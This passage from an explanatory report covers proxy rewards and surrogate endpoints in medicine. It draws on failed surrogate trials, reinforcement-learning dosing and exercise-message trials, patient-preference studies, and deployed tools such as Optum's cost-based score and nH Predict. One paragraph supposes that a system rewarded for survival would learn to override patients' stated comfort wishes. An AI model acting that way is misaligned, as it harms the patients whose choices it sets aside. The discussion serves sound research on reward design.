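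For eight hours, doctors in one group aimed for a refill time of 3 seconds or less and checked it every half hour. In the other group, they aimed to bring lactate back to normal or lower it by 20% every two hours. Within 28 days, 34.9% of the 212 patients in the refill group died, compared with 43.4% of the 212 in the lactate group. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Organ failure after three days was also slightly milder in the refill group.

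Lactate falls slowly and can stay high for reasons other than poor blood flow, so doctors trying to lower it may keep giving fluid after it has stopped helping. Refill time responds within minutes, so doctors can see sooner when to stop. The trial somewhat supports short-term feedback, since patients treated using the faster signal did at least as well as those treated using the slower one.

ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 (2025) compared a six-hour plan based on refill time with usual care in 1,467 patients. The researchers compared each patient in one group with every patient in the other group from the same stratum, first on death, then on time spent on organ support, and finally on time in hospital. The patient treated under the plan did better in 48.9% of the comparisons, and the patient given usual care in 42.1%.

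Most of that advantage came from shorter organ support. Differences in survival favoured the plan in 19.1% of comparisons and usual care in 17.8%. The plan also used pulse pressure, ultrasound and tests of whether fluid would help, so the result does not show that refill time alone is a good reward. The order of the comparisons reflected a judgement about priorities, although few patients would object to putting death first.

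### Targets that held up

Pursuing some short-term targets has led to better outcomes when researchers followed patients for longer. In HIV, the leading example is viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. The SMART trial (2006) randomized 5,472 people with HIV into two groups. One group took medicine continuously to keep the virus suppressed. The other stopped when their CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys, was high enough, and restarted when it fell too low. The first group had 47 deaths or serious HIV-related infections and cancers, and the second had 120.

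The CD4 count also predicts illness, but raising it does not always help. Two trials published in 2009 tested interleukin-2, which increases the number of CD4 cells, in about 5,800 people who were taking HIV drugs. CD4 counts rose, but infections and deaths did not clearly fall. HIV drugs raise the count by stopping the virus, which interleukin-2 does not do. The same improvement in a marker can therefore have different implications for patients' health, depending on how a treatment produced it.

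Lowering high blood pressure is another success. The SPRINT trial (2015) randomized 9,361 people at high risk of heart disease to a systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) target of below 120 or below 140 mm Hg. After about three years, 155 people in the lower-target group had died, compared with 210 in the other, but the lower target caused more fainting and kidney injury. Ettehad and colleagues (2016) pooled 123 blood-pressure trials with more than 600,000 participants and found that each 10 mm Hg reduction lowered strokes by about 27% and deaths by about 13%.

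Before CAST, doctors knew that people with more extra heartbeats died more often, but not whether suppressing them would help. Many blood pressure drugs that work in different ways prevent strokes, which is strong evidence that high blood pressure itself does damage. The benefit also outweighs the drugs' other effects for most people at high risk.

Blood pressure worked well as a target over several years in SPRINT, which enrolled adults at risk of heart disease, but not in the failed trial of 546C88, a drug given to patients in septic shock. A researcher who uses blood pressure to reward a treatment policy in intensive care therefore cannot rely on the evidence from SPRINT.

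### How researchers validate a surrogate endpoint

The statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict definition in 1989. A surrogate endpoint is valid for a treatment if a test for an effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the real outcome. Researchers usually check this with four criteria:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the real outcome.
- The surrogate is associated with the real outcome.
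- Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the real outcome.

If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the real outcome, the fourth criterion says that:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Suppose 400 of 1,000 untreated patients have a good reading, compared with 700 of 1,000 treated patients, and that 10% of patients with a good reading die, compared with 30% of those with a poor one. If the surrogate captures the drug's whole effect, there should be 220 deaths without the drug and 160 with it. If a trial instead finds 200 deaths with the drug, it prevented 20 deaths rather than 60. The surrogate overstated the benefit threefold because the drug also does harm that the reading doesn't reflect.

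The fourth criterion is hard to confirm. A trial may find no leftover effect only because it was too small to detect one. Comparing patients with the same reading after treatment breaks randomization, since a treated patient and an untreated patient may have reached that reading for different reasons. The second criterion also requires data on the real outcome.

Researchers therefore also compare results across many trials. If a surrogate is reliable, treatments that improve it more should improve the real outcome more. Ettehad and colleagues found this pattern for blood pressure. The blood sugar results from three large trials, ACCORD, ADVANCE and VADT, did not follow it, according to the figures in *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*.

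| Trial | People | HbA1c, intensive and standard | Difference | Change in deaths with intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE | 11,140 | 6.4% and 7.0% | 0.6 points | 7% lower (not significant) |
| ACCORD | 10,251 | 6.4% and 7.5% | 1.1 points | 22% higher |
| VADT | 1,791 | 6.9% and 8.4% | 1.5 points | 6.5% higher (not significant) |

Three trials are too few to properly validate HbA1c as a surrogate for survival, and their patients and drugs differed. But the trials with larger reductions in HbA1c did not have fewer deaths. HbA1c has a better record of predicting damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes, so it may be a reasonable surrogate for blindness and a poor one for survival.

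Few of the measurements used in intensive care have passed such tests. Verghis and colleagues found 294 different outcomes other than death and quality of life in 58 trials. They ask how a change in the SOFA score by day 3 would translate into deaths by day 60, and they call for urgent work to validate such measures. Researchers who use SOFA as a reward face the same question, and they assume an answer when they set the weights in their formulas.

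### Trials of learned treatment policies

Insulin dosing has the most direct trials. Wang and colleagues, whose 16-patient study had no comparison group, trained their dosing policy with a score for each glucose reading. In the formula's standard form, the score peaks at 1 for a reading of about 6.2 millimoles per litre, falls to 0 at 3.9 and 10.0, and is −1 for any reading below 3.9 or above about 12. A mild low therefore gets the same score as a life-threatening one.

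The policy also gives little weight to readings more than a few days ahead. It takes seven steps a day with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, so a reading five days away counts for about 2.5% of its full value (0.9 to the power of 35). Wang and colleagues limited the risk by also training the policy to stay close to the doses doctors had chosen.

Some of the same researchers then ran a randomized trial of an AI dosing system based on their earlier work. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to insulin doses recommended by the system or chosen by senior specialists. Doctors reviewed each recommendation and accepted 98.9%.

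Over five days, patients' glucose was between 3.9 and 10.0 millimoles per litre 76.4% of the time in the AI group and 73.6% of the time in the specialists' group. The trial was designed to show that the system was not much worse than specialists, and it did. Neither group had an episode of severe low blood sugar. This is useful evidence for hospitals with few specialists, but the target range is also where the earlier policy's score was above zero. The trial therefore shows that such a system can control glucose safely for a few days, but it does not show that patients will have fewer complications.

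A trial of insulin pumps had a similar result. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (2026) describes this small crossover trial, in which each patient tried both a neural network and an established algorithm for controlling the pump. The neural network kept glucose in range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the established algorithm, and needed only a sixth of the computation.

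A much larger trial tested messages that encourage people to walk. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) randomized 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers to one of four groups for 60 days. One group received no messages, one received messages at random, and one received messages based on a survey about what kept them from exercising. For the fourth group, a learned policy chose the topic of each message and whether to send it in the morning or the afternoon. Its reward was the number of steps in the next 24 hours, relative to the person's usual number.

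The researchers analysed the 7,711 people who met the entry criteria and had enough step data. The table shows how many more daily steps the learned policy added than each alternative did.

| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 (not significant) |
| Survey-based messages | 238 | 135 (not significant) |

In the second month, the policy still did better than no messages, but it did not clearly beat the other kinds of message, which was the study's main test. The policy may have lost its advantage as people got used to the messages, an effect it could not take into account because it chose each message only for its effect on the next day. However, a separate analysis found no clear sign that its advantage over no messages shrank from day to day, so the decline may also be due to chance. Two months is also too short to show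 whether people became healthier.

### What the drug trials imply for learned policies

Doctors in three of the failed drug trials already adjusted treatment to each patient. In CAST, they chose each patient's drug by its effect on that patient's heartbeat. In ACCORD, they changed patients' diabetes drugs as their blood sugar readings changed. In the 546C88 trial, they set each infusion by the patient's blood pressure. A learned policy that adjusted doses more precisely to the same targets would not have solved the problem.

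CAST also shows the limits of the remedy in the earlier numerical example about heart rhythm, where better information let a system treat only the patients who would benefit. CAST doctors had already selected the patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, and the additional deaths occurred among those patients. A reward for suppressing extra beats would not have reflected those deaths, so a policy would have needed to learn from deaths, or some other sign of harm, which patients to leave untreated.

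Most of these trials tested a new drug or pushed a target well beyond usual care, so they do not show that every policy trained on a short-term target will harm patients. A policy that makes small changes to doses doctors already use, as the insulin systems do, carries less risk. It can also respond to side effects if the reward includes them, and it may do better than doctors at reaching a target known to help, such as lower blood pressure in people at high risk of stroke.

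The additional deaths in ACCORD appeared over several years, so five days of tighter control on a hospital ward may do no lasting harm. But if a system managed a person's diabetes for years, only a far larger trial could rule out a similar effect. Researchers would need about 6,700 people in each group and several years of follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths like ACCORD's, from 4% to 5%.

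## What patients say they want from treatment

The researchers in these trials counted deaths. Most seriously ill people want to live, but many want to only under certain conditions. In *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients*, Fried, Bradley and colleagues (2002) interviewed 226 people aged 60 or over who had cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease and a limited time to live. They asked them whether they would accept various treatments if they would otherwise die from their disease.

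Almost everyone (98.7%) would accept an easy treatment that restored their current health. Of these people, 11.2% would refuse it if it meant a long hospital stay, many tests or invasive procedures. Many more would refuse if they would survive with severe physical limitations (74.4%) or severe cognitive impairment (88.8%). A sepsis reward of +15 for leaving intensive care alive gives full credit for both outcomes.

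A much larger US survey found a similar pattern. In *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization*, Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2025) used interviews in which 5,373 older adults imagined being seriously ill at the end of their lives. In one scenario they were in constant, severe pain but could think and function. In the other they had no pain but could not speak, walk or recognise anyone. Sixty-nine percent said they would refuse life-prolonging treatment in both. About 26% would accept it in the pain scenario and 15% in the disability scenario.

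*Patient preferences for outcomes in critical care trials (OPTICS)* describes a session in which 31 older citizens ranked 11 outcomes of intensive care. They put permanent brain dysfunction, quality of life and the need for long-term institutional care at the top. Length of hospital stay, which some ventilator rewards include, was among the bottom three. Of the 27 who answered a further question, 24 said they would accept a therapy with a higher death rate if survivors had a better quality of life. The group was small, and its members were not intensive-care patients.

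### Ranking, trading time and choosing between packages

In *Health outcome prioritization to elicit preferences of older persons*, Fried, Tinetti and colleagues (2011) asked people aged 65 or over to rank four outcomes by placing them on a scale: keeping their independence, staying alive, reducing pain and reducing other symptoms. Interviewers judged that 73% of the 81 participants understood the task well. The review *Priorities of patients with multimorbidity and of clinicians regarding treatment* pooled four studies that used this tool. Across those studies, independence came first most often, followed by staying alive.

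A later British survey found the opposite order. Sathanapally, Chudasama and colleagues (2024), in *Health outcome priorities of people with multiple long-term conditions*, surveyed 2,454 people aged 45 or over. Only 884 gave a full ranking without ties, and 44% of those put staying alive first, compared with 33% for independence. The younger age range explains part of the difference, since people over 65 were more likely to choose independence. The other 1,570 people gave two outcomes the same score or left one blank. Some may have misunderstood the task, but others may have been unwilling to rank one outcome above another, and a reward function would still have to assign weights to the outcomes for them.

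Rankings do not show how much of one thing a person would give up for another. Time trade-off does. Suppose a researcher asks the man on dialysis from the first section to imagine ten more years in his present health, and then asks how many years in full health would be just as good. If he says seven, each year of his present life counts as 0.7 of a healthy year. He might also say that ten years on a more demanding treatment would be worth only 5.5 healthy years. If his present treatment would give him six years and the demanding one seven, the totals are:

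present treatment: 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 healthy years

demanding treatment: 7 × 0.55 = 3.85 healthy years

The shorter life is better by his own answers. If another patient answered nine and eight, the weights would be 0.9 and 0.8 and the totals would be 5.4 and 5.6, so the longer life would be better.

This calculation assumes that every year in the same state is worth the same. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks* reports interviews with Australian adults as they made choices of this kind. Almost half preferred a short time in a very poor state to both immediate death and a long time in that state. The limit to what they could endure ranged from three months to two years. A reward that adds a fixed amount for each month alive cannot represent this preference, because more months are always better if the amount is positive, and immediate death is best if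 it is negative.

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between two packages that differ in several ways at once. *Intensive care doctors and nurses personal preferences for Intensive Care*, for example, varied the loss of independence, the chance of death, the length of hospital treatment, cognitive disability and the burden on others. A statistical model estimates how much each feature influences the choices, which gives a rate of exchange:

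months of survival traded = value of the improvement ÷ value of one extra month

*Patient and caregiver benefit‐risk preferences for nonmetastatic castration‐resistant prostate cancer treatment* reports a figure of 8.7 months for reducing cognitive problems from moderate to mild. *Understanding what matters to metastatic castration‐resistant prostate cancer (mCRPC) patients* reports that 160 patients with more advanced disease would trade an average of 4.6 months to go from severe fatigue to none, and 3.1 months to go from severe nausea to none. But some of these patients would not give up any of their top priority for anything else, so the averages do not describe them.

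### The answer depends on the question

Thomsen, Trigui and colleagues (2026), in *Living longer or living better*, surveyed survivors of head and neck cancer, most of whom were free of tumours. They used answers to nine statements to class 53.0% of 202 people as favouring quality of life, 21.8% as favouring length of life and 25.2% as having no clear preference. Yet 61% mostly or completely agreed that they would accept a treatment that was hard to bear if it raised their chance of living longer by even one percent, and 66% agreed that if a burdensome treatment might not extend their life, they would rather have one that emphasised quality of life. At least 27% must have agreed with both statements, which are hard to reconcile.

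*Assessment of Self-reported Prognostic Expectations of People Undergoing Dialysis* found that 84.0% of 996 dialysis patients would probably or definitely want resuscitation if their heart stopped, but 48.3% would put relief of pain and discomfort ahead of a longer life. These answers are compatible, because a person can want to be rescued from a sudden death and still not want a long decline. A reward with a single weight for survival would value survival equally in both cases.

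Patients asked open questions name goals that medical records rarely contain. In *Patient-Centered Priorities for Older Adults in Ambulatory Care*, Schiltz, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) analysed how 388,046 older patients at US walk-in clinics answered the question "What matters most to you?" Social activities came first, at 48.6%, ahead of health (21.0%), independence (17.0%) and family togetherness (10.5%). *Assessing what matters most in older emergency department patients* reports how 1,349 older patients in a Swiss emergency department answered the same question. Medical issues came first, at 37.4%, as might be expected in an emergency.

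The clinic figures also changed quickly between 2021 and 2024. The share of patients who named social activities rose from 38.6% to 54.9%, and the share who named family togetherness fell from 16.8% to 6.3%. Clinicians sorted each answer into one of five categories, so some of this shift may reflect how they recorded the answers.

### When patients prefer the short-term benefit

Some patients are better served by a treatment with lower long-term survival. In the 1970s, people with operable lung cancer could choose surgery or radiotherapy. Surgery offered better five-year survival but carried a risk of death from the operation, which radiotherapy avoided. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients and found them quite averse to any chance of dying immediately. When the researchers combined these attitudes with survival data, radiotherapy was the better choice for several of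 the patients.

An invented example shows how this can happen. The last column counts the first year in full and then applies a patient's own discount factor of 0.8 a year.

| Treatment | What happens to 100 patients | Alive after 5 years | Average years lived | Discounted years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 10 die at once, 50 live 2 years, 40 live 10 years | 40 | 5.0 | about 2.7 |
| Radiotherapy | 70 live 3 years, 30 live 8 years | 30 | 4.5 | about 3.0 |

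Surgery gives better five-year survival and average survival, but this patient should choose radiotherapy because surgery is the better choice only if the patient's discount factor is above about 0.91. A researcher can estimate the factor by asking the patient about a hypothetical gamble. Someone with a factor of 0.8 would value about two years and eight months of certain life as much as a coin toss between dying now and living ten years. This factor reflects what the patient values, unlike a discount chosen to help an algorithm learn.

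Patients sometimes accept large risks for a chance at a cure or a longer life. *Risk acceptance and risk aversion*, a later article on lung surgery, reports that people who are certain to have progressive cancer and have no other hope of a cure will accept an extremely high risk of dying from the operation. Warner (2012), in *Gambling on cancer treatments*, describes a survey of more than a hundred cancer patients in which a clear majority preferred a 10% chance of at least four more years to a guaranteed extra year or two. Whether a patient accepts an early risk seems to depend largely on what they would get by refusing it.

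Few people near the end of life put survival first. *Social and clinical determinants of preferences and their achievement* covers 138 older people receiving palliative care in London, Dublin and New York. Only 3% said that extending life mattered more than its quality, 54% preferred to improve the quality of the time they had left, and 39% valued the two equally. However, the review *Quality of life versus length of life considerations in cancer patients* cites a study in which women with recurrent ovarian cancer put length of life first and chose aggressive treatment.

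It is unclear how much survival people give up by putting comfort first. *Quality or quantity of life?* (Aleixo, Ani and Sedhom, 2025) followed 181 older adults with cancer and found no sign that the 82 who put quality of life first died sooner. But the two groups received broadly similar care, apart from more radiotherapy among those who favoured quality, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when doctors act on that preference. *Medical care inconsistent with patients' treatment goals* (2002) found that more than a third of seriously ill people who preferred comfort care believed their treatment conflicted with that wish. This mismatch was associated with longer survival, so a system trained on such records and rewarded for survival would learn to override these patients' wishes.

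### How well doctors know what patients want

Doctors may not be able to supply the weights, even though they see many patients, because their own preferences can differ from patients' in either direction. The review *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* includes a survey by Vaz-Luis and colleagues, who asked whether six months of chemotherapy would be worthwhile for different gains in survival.

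| Extra survival | Doctors who said yes | Patients who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% | 42% |
| 2 months | 37% | 57% |
| 6 months | 86% | 79% |
| 12 months | 97% | 93% |

Patients were much more willing than doctors to have chemotherapy for an extra month or two of life. In another survey in the review, respondents chose between 24 months of life with a substantial risk of severe side effects and three pain-free months without cancer treatment. Eighty percent of doctors chose the 24 months, but only half the patients did.

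Health professionals and older people also disagree about what makes a state of health bad. In *Comparing the health state preferences of older persons*, older people gave more weight than the professionals did to illnesses and physical limitations, and less weight to pain and social functioning.

These studies compare what each group would choose, but they don't test whether doctors know what a particular patient wants. On that question, *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes for end-of-life care matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. An algorithm that infers its weights from doctors' past decisions, as in the ventilator study by Yu and colleagues, would learn from any such mismatches.

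### Changing priorities and whose judgement counts

Some people change their minds about a treatment when they learn how likely it is to work. *Factors that predict outcome of intensive care treatment in very elderly patients* describes a study of people aged 65 or over in which 41% wanted resuscitation if their heart stopped. After they learned that only 10% to 17% of patients survive it, that share fell to 22%.

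Patients may also change their minds as they adapt to illness. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, patients with this skin cancer would give up an average of 3 years of life for perfect health until death, compared with 4 years for healthy people and 5 for doctors. To live eight weeks longer, 44% of patients would accept more side effects, compared with 26% of healthy people and 17% of care providers. Illness may have changed what the patients valued, although the groups could have differed in other ways.

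Suppose a woman of 70 says she would rather die than lose the ability to walk. Doctors save her life after a severe infection, and a year later she uses a wheelchair and is glad to be alive. One position is that the doctors should have followed her earlier judgement, because it was her life, she was competent to choose, and they had to act before her view changed. But she was predicting how she would feel in a condition she had never experienced. People also cannot foresee every situation. A patient with lung cancer who refuses a ventilator may not have considered needing one for a few days because of a treatable heart problem.

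Another position is that a patient's later judgment should take priority, because by then the patient knows what life after treatment is like. But only survivors can give a later judgment. If a system is rewarded for the average satisfaction of survivors, its reward rises when the patients who would have been least satisfied die. Patients can also adapt to a disability that better care would have prevented, so their satisfaction does not show that the care was good.

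A third position relies on the judgement the woman would reach after a full discussion, in which she hears the odds, learns how others have adapted and has time to reconsider. This keeps the decision hers and corrects mistakes about the facts. However, the person leading the discussion can influence her judgement. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) tested this kind of influence on the choice between lung surgery and radiotherapy. Participants found surgery more attractive when the researchers gave the chance of living than when they gave the equivalent chance of dying. The effect appeared among 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors, so medical training did not remove it.

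Discussion can settle the matter if the woman's earlier view rested on a mistake about life in a wheelchair, but it may not if she knew she would probably adapt and still did not want that life. A similar question arises when people regret time spent on an app they chose to open. In septic shock, there may be no time for discussion and the patient may be unable to take part, so relatives often decide. Most patients want their relatives to have some leeway.

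Even a clear preference may have little effect on care. In the survey by Skolarus and colleagues, people who said they would refuse life-prolonging treatment later received about as much of it as those who said they would accept it. Follow-up averaged about four and a half years, so some people may have changed their minds, and others may never have faced a situation like those they imagined.

### Care planned around patients' priorities

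*Patient Priorities–Aligned Care for Older Adults With Multiple Conditions* (Tinetti, Hashmi and colleagues, 2024) describes Patient Priorities Care, a method for making patients' stated preferences part of ordinary treatment. A trained clinic staff member helps the patient name a specific, realistic goal, the kinds of care they find helpful or too burdensome, and the health problem they most want to address. The doctor sees these answers in the medical record and uses them to decide with the patient what to start, stop or continue. They then check whether each change helps with the goal.

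*What's Next for Patient Experience Measurement?* (Tinetti, 2019) gives examples of what patients say. One says that muscle pain from medication makes it hard to be active. Another gets shaky from low blood sugar and suspects they are taking too much of something. A reward based on average blood sugar could miss the second complaint.

The first controlled trial of this method compared it with usual care, but did not assign patients at random. According to the John A. Hartford Foundation's *Association of Patient Priorities–Aligned Decision-Making With Patient Outcomes*, patients treated with the method reported a greater reduction in treatment burden than those who received usual care. Tinetti reports that their doctors stopped twice as many medications, ordered 80% fewer tests and added 40% fewer self-care tasks than doctors providing usual care.

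Less treatment benefits only patients who want less. In *Outcome preferences of older people with multiple chronic conditions and hypertension*, 207 older people with high blood pressure and at least two other conditions compared 11 outcomes. They were most worried about stroke and least worried about the burden of treatment.

The second trial compared 129 patients at one Ohio clinic with 135 at another. The table gives the results after nine months, except for days in care, which are given after a year. The results are adjusted for differences between the groups.

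| Outcome | Priorities care | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of treatment (0 to 150, lower is better) | 12.7 | 17.9 |
| Asked by their clinician what they thought best about medicines | 72.5% | 52.1% |
| Top score for shared decision-making | 58.5% | 61.9% |
| Days lost to death, hospital, nursing home or procedures | 8.7 | 13.4 |
| Ability to take part in social activities (6 to 30, higher is better) | 21.9 | 21.6 |

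None of these differences was statistically significant. The pandemic had forced the researchers to cut their planned enrolment from 500 to 250, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Patients at the two clinics were also equally likely to think their care was directed at their goals, which was the method's main purpose.

Tinetti and colleagues also summarise three reviews of similar programmes for people with several chronic conditions. Patients in some programmes were more likely to feel that their care related to their goals, but the reviews found no difference in health-related quality of life or health care use. Obtaining a patient's own weights for an algorithm would require the same kind of conversation.

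## Health-care systems already in use

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use predictions to choose who gets extra help and to plan how long care should last. Most of these tools do not learn from rewards, but the number they predict can fail to reflect patients' needs in the same ways a proxy reward can.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Care-management programmes give people with complicated illnesses more time with nurses, help with appointments and closer follow-up. Places are limited, so many health systems use commercial software to rank their patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically flagged patients who scored in the top 3%. Its designers had left race out of the data it used.

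The score predicted what each patient's care would cost. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed a problem.

The cost of health care depends on access to care as well as on illness. Two women might have equally severe diabetes and heart failure. One has paid sick leave and sees a cardiologist, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other misses appointments because she cannot leave work, and her care costs $7,000. An accurate prediction of cost ranks the first woman higher, although the second probably needs more help.

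In the hospital's records, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Poverty, difficulty getting to a clinic, distrust of doctors and unequal treatment by doctors could all contribute to this gap. Because of this gap, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and their blood pressure and diabetes were less well controlled.

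To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows the size of the problem, not the performance of a new model. When the researchers trained their own models on the same records, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% under a model that predicted total cost and 26.7% under one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

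The researchers then worked with the manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. When the score combined predicted health with predicted cost, the difference in illness between Black and White patients with the same score fell by 84%.

The model was at fault because it predicted cost, which was the wrong quantity. A hospital that followed the score exactly as intended would still have passed over the same patients. Predicting cost over five years instead of one would not have helped if the second woman kept missing appointments. The model's prediction would have been good for a different purpose, such as setting next year's budget.

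Press reports identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a part of UnitedHealth Group. Optum replied that cost was only one piece of information the product offered doctors. A federal rule issued in 2024 required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to find and reduce discrimination caused by such tools, but it did not specify what the tools should predict. Vendors seldom publish what their scores predict, so outsiders can't easily tell how many have stopped using cost.

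### Forecasting how long a patient will need care

Another Optum business, naviHealth, developed nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a skilled nursing facility. The tool compares each new patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry.

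*Beyond Prediction* distinguishes models that forecast what will happen from systems that recommend what to do. The lawsuits over nH Predict depend on whether insurers treated its forecasts as decisions.

The lead plaintiff in the first case is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that his records show these fractures, that appeals were made for him and that the later care was not covered. The parties dispute how the company reached its decision.

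#### What the plaintiffs allege

In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict was the main factor in how much care patients received. They say it relies on superficial demographic information and that UnitedHealth made its nurses and doctors follow the result even when a patient's own circumstances warranted more care. The company had promised in its contracts that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions.

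The complaint also alleges that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate. AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, a law firm's summary, quotes this claim and another that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Potter explains that the 90% is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. At these rates, if 10,000 patients were refused, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Those results cannot show how many of the 9,980 unchallenged refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while others with strong cases may be too ill or tired to do so.

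Appeals are more common across private Medicare plans as a whole. According to figures Potter cites, these plans denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so about one denial in ten was reversed. The share of denials that stand is a poor measure of an insurer's reviews, since most stand only because nobody challenges them.

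Potter also describes internal naviHealth documents, first reported by the news outlet STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days. Staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. That would leave staff almost no room for judgement if the target applied to each patient, though they could balance longer stays with shorter ones if it applied to the average. Either way, they would have a reason to favour the forecast over their own observations of the patient.

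#### What the insurers answer

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "data-driven care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan ahead. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, work with patients and facilities and can approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the patient's clinical information and decides under Medicare's rules. Medicare covers care in a nursing facility only for people who need skilled care every day and cannot practically get it elsewhere.

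Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit. In the *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025), Humana calls the allegations "categorically false" and says that physicians made every denial individually. It also says that the proposed class probably includes millions of members for whom nobody used the tool.

Even if a physician signed every denial, as both insurers say, the forecast could still have influenced those denials. A coordinator who expects a patient to leave on day 17 may send the case for review on day 16. Establishing whether this happened would require evidence of how staff worked in practice, not just a description of the formal rules.

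#### What courts and investigators have found

No court has decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. In February 2025, the judge in the UnitedHealth case dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two are contract claims that depend on whether the company kept its promise about who would make decisions, so either side could win regardless of whether the forecasts were accurate.

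In its March *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's purpose and expected savings, and about how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who used it. These documents could show whether the 1% target shaped decisions. The company does not have to produce the data, rules or source code. The court also accepted evidence that naviHealth does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals, which narrows the dispute to skilled nursing facilities.

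The same order cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth hired naviHealth to review claims when it began using nH Predict, so new reviewers or stricter procedures, rather than the software, could explain some or all of the rise. The rate also does not show how many of the patients denied care needed it.

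All three of the main cases against insurers are still at the stage of deciding whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of a larger group:

- **UnitedHealth:** Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for the plaintiffs' request and a trial-ready date of December 2027. At a hearing in September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let the company amend its defence and asked both sides to propose later deadlines, so these dates may move.
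- **Humana:** Claims for breach of contract, unjust enrichment and fraud survived a ruling in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) set an October 15 deadline for the plaintiffs' request, with further arguments due until April 2027.
- **Cigna:** This case concerns another system, PxDx, which the complaint says let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. A *Minute Order* (2026) also set October 15 for the request, with a final reply due in February 2027.

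If the plaintiffs' account of nH Predict is right, the main fault lay in how the organisation used it. A forecast of a typical stay is useful for arranging a wheelchair or a relative's time off work. It is the wrong measure of how much care a particular patient needs, because some patients recover more slowly than others who looked similar on admission. Using it to decide when to stop paying would also make its accuracy hard to check. If insurers stop paying on the forecast day, many patients will leave then, and their records will appear to confirm the forecast.

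If the allegation against PxDx is true, the fault would lie almost entirely in the doctors' review. Software can correctly match a diagnosis to a list of approved tests, but a doctor who spends a second on each claim cannot notice when a patient is an exception.

### Health coaching that counts the cost of a prompt

Designers of some phone-based health programmes anticipated the conflict between early and later results. The first trial of HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks, followed 44 adults for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app randomly sent or withheld a suggestion. Klasnja and colleagues reported in 2019 that a suggestion increased steps in the next 30 minutes by an average of 14%, or 35 steps. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The increase was 66% at the start of the trial but shrank over the following weeks.

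A system rewarded only for the count in those 30 minutes would send a suggestion whenever it predicted any increase. But each suggestion might annoy the user or make the next one easier to ignore, and the 30-minute count would not measure either effect.

Liao, Greenewald and colleagues therefore added a measure of recent prompting, called dosage, when they built a learning version of HeartSteps. They described it in *Personalized HeartSteps* (2020). After each opportunity to send a message, the app updates the dosage:

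new dosage = λ × old dosage + (1 if the app sent a message, otherwise 0)

The factor λ (lambda), which is between 0 and 1, makes older messages count for less. If λ is 0.95, a message counts for half as much after about 14 opportunities, or just under three days at five a day. A person who gets every possible message would approach a dosage of 20.

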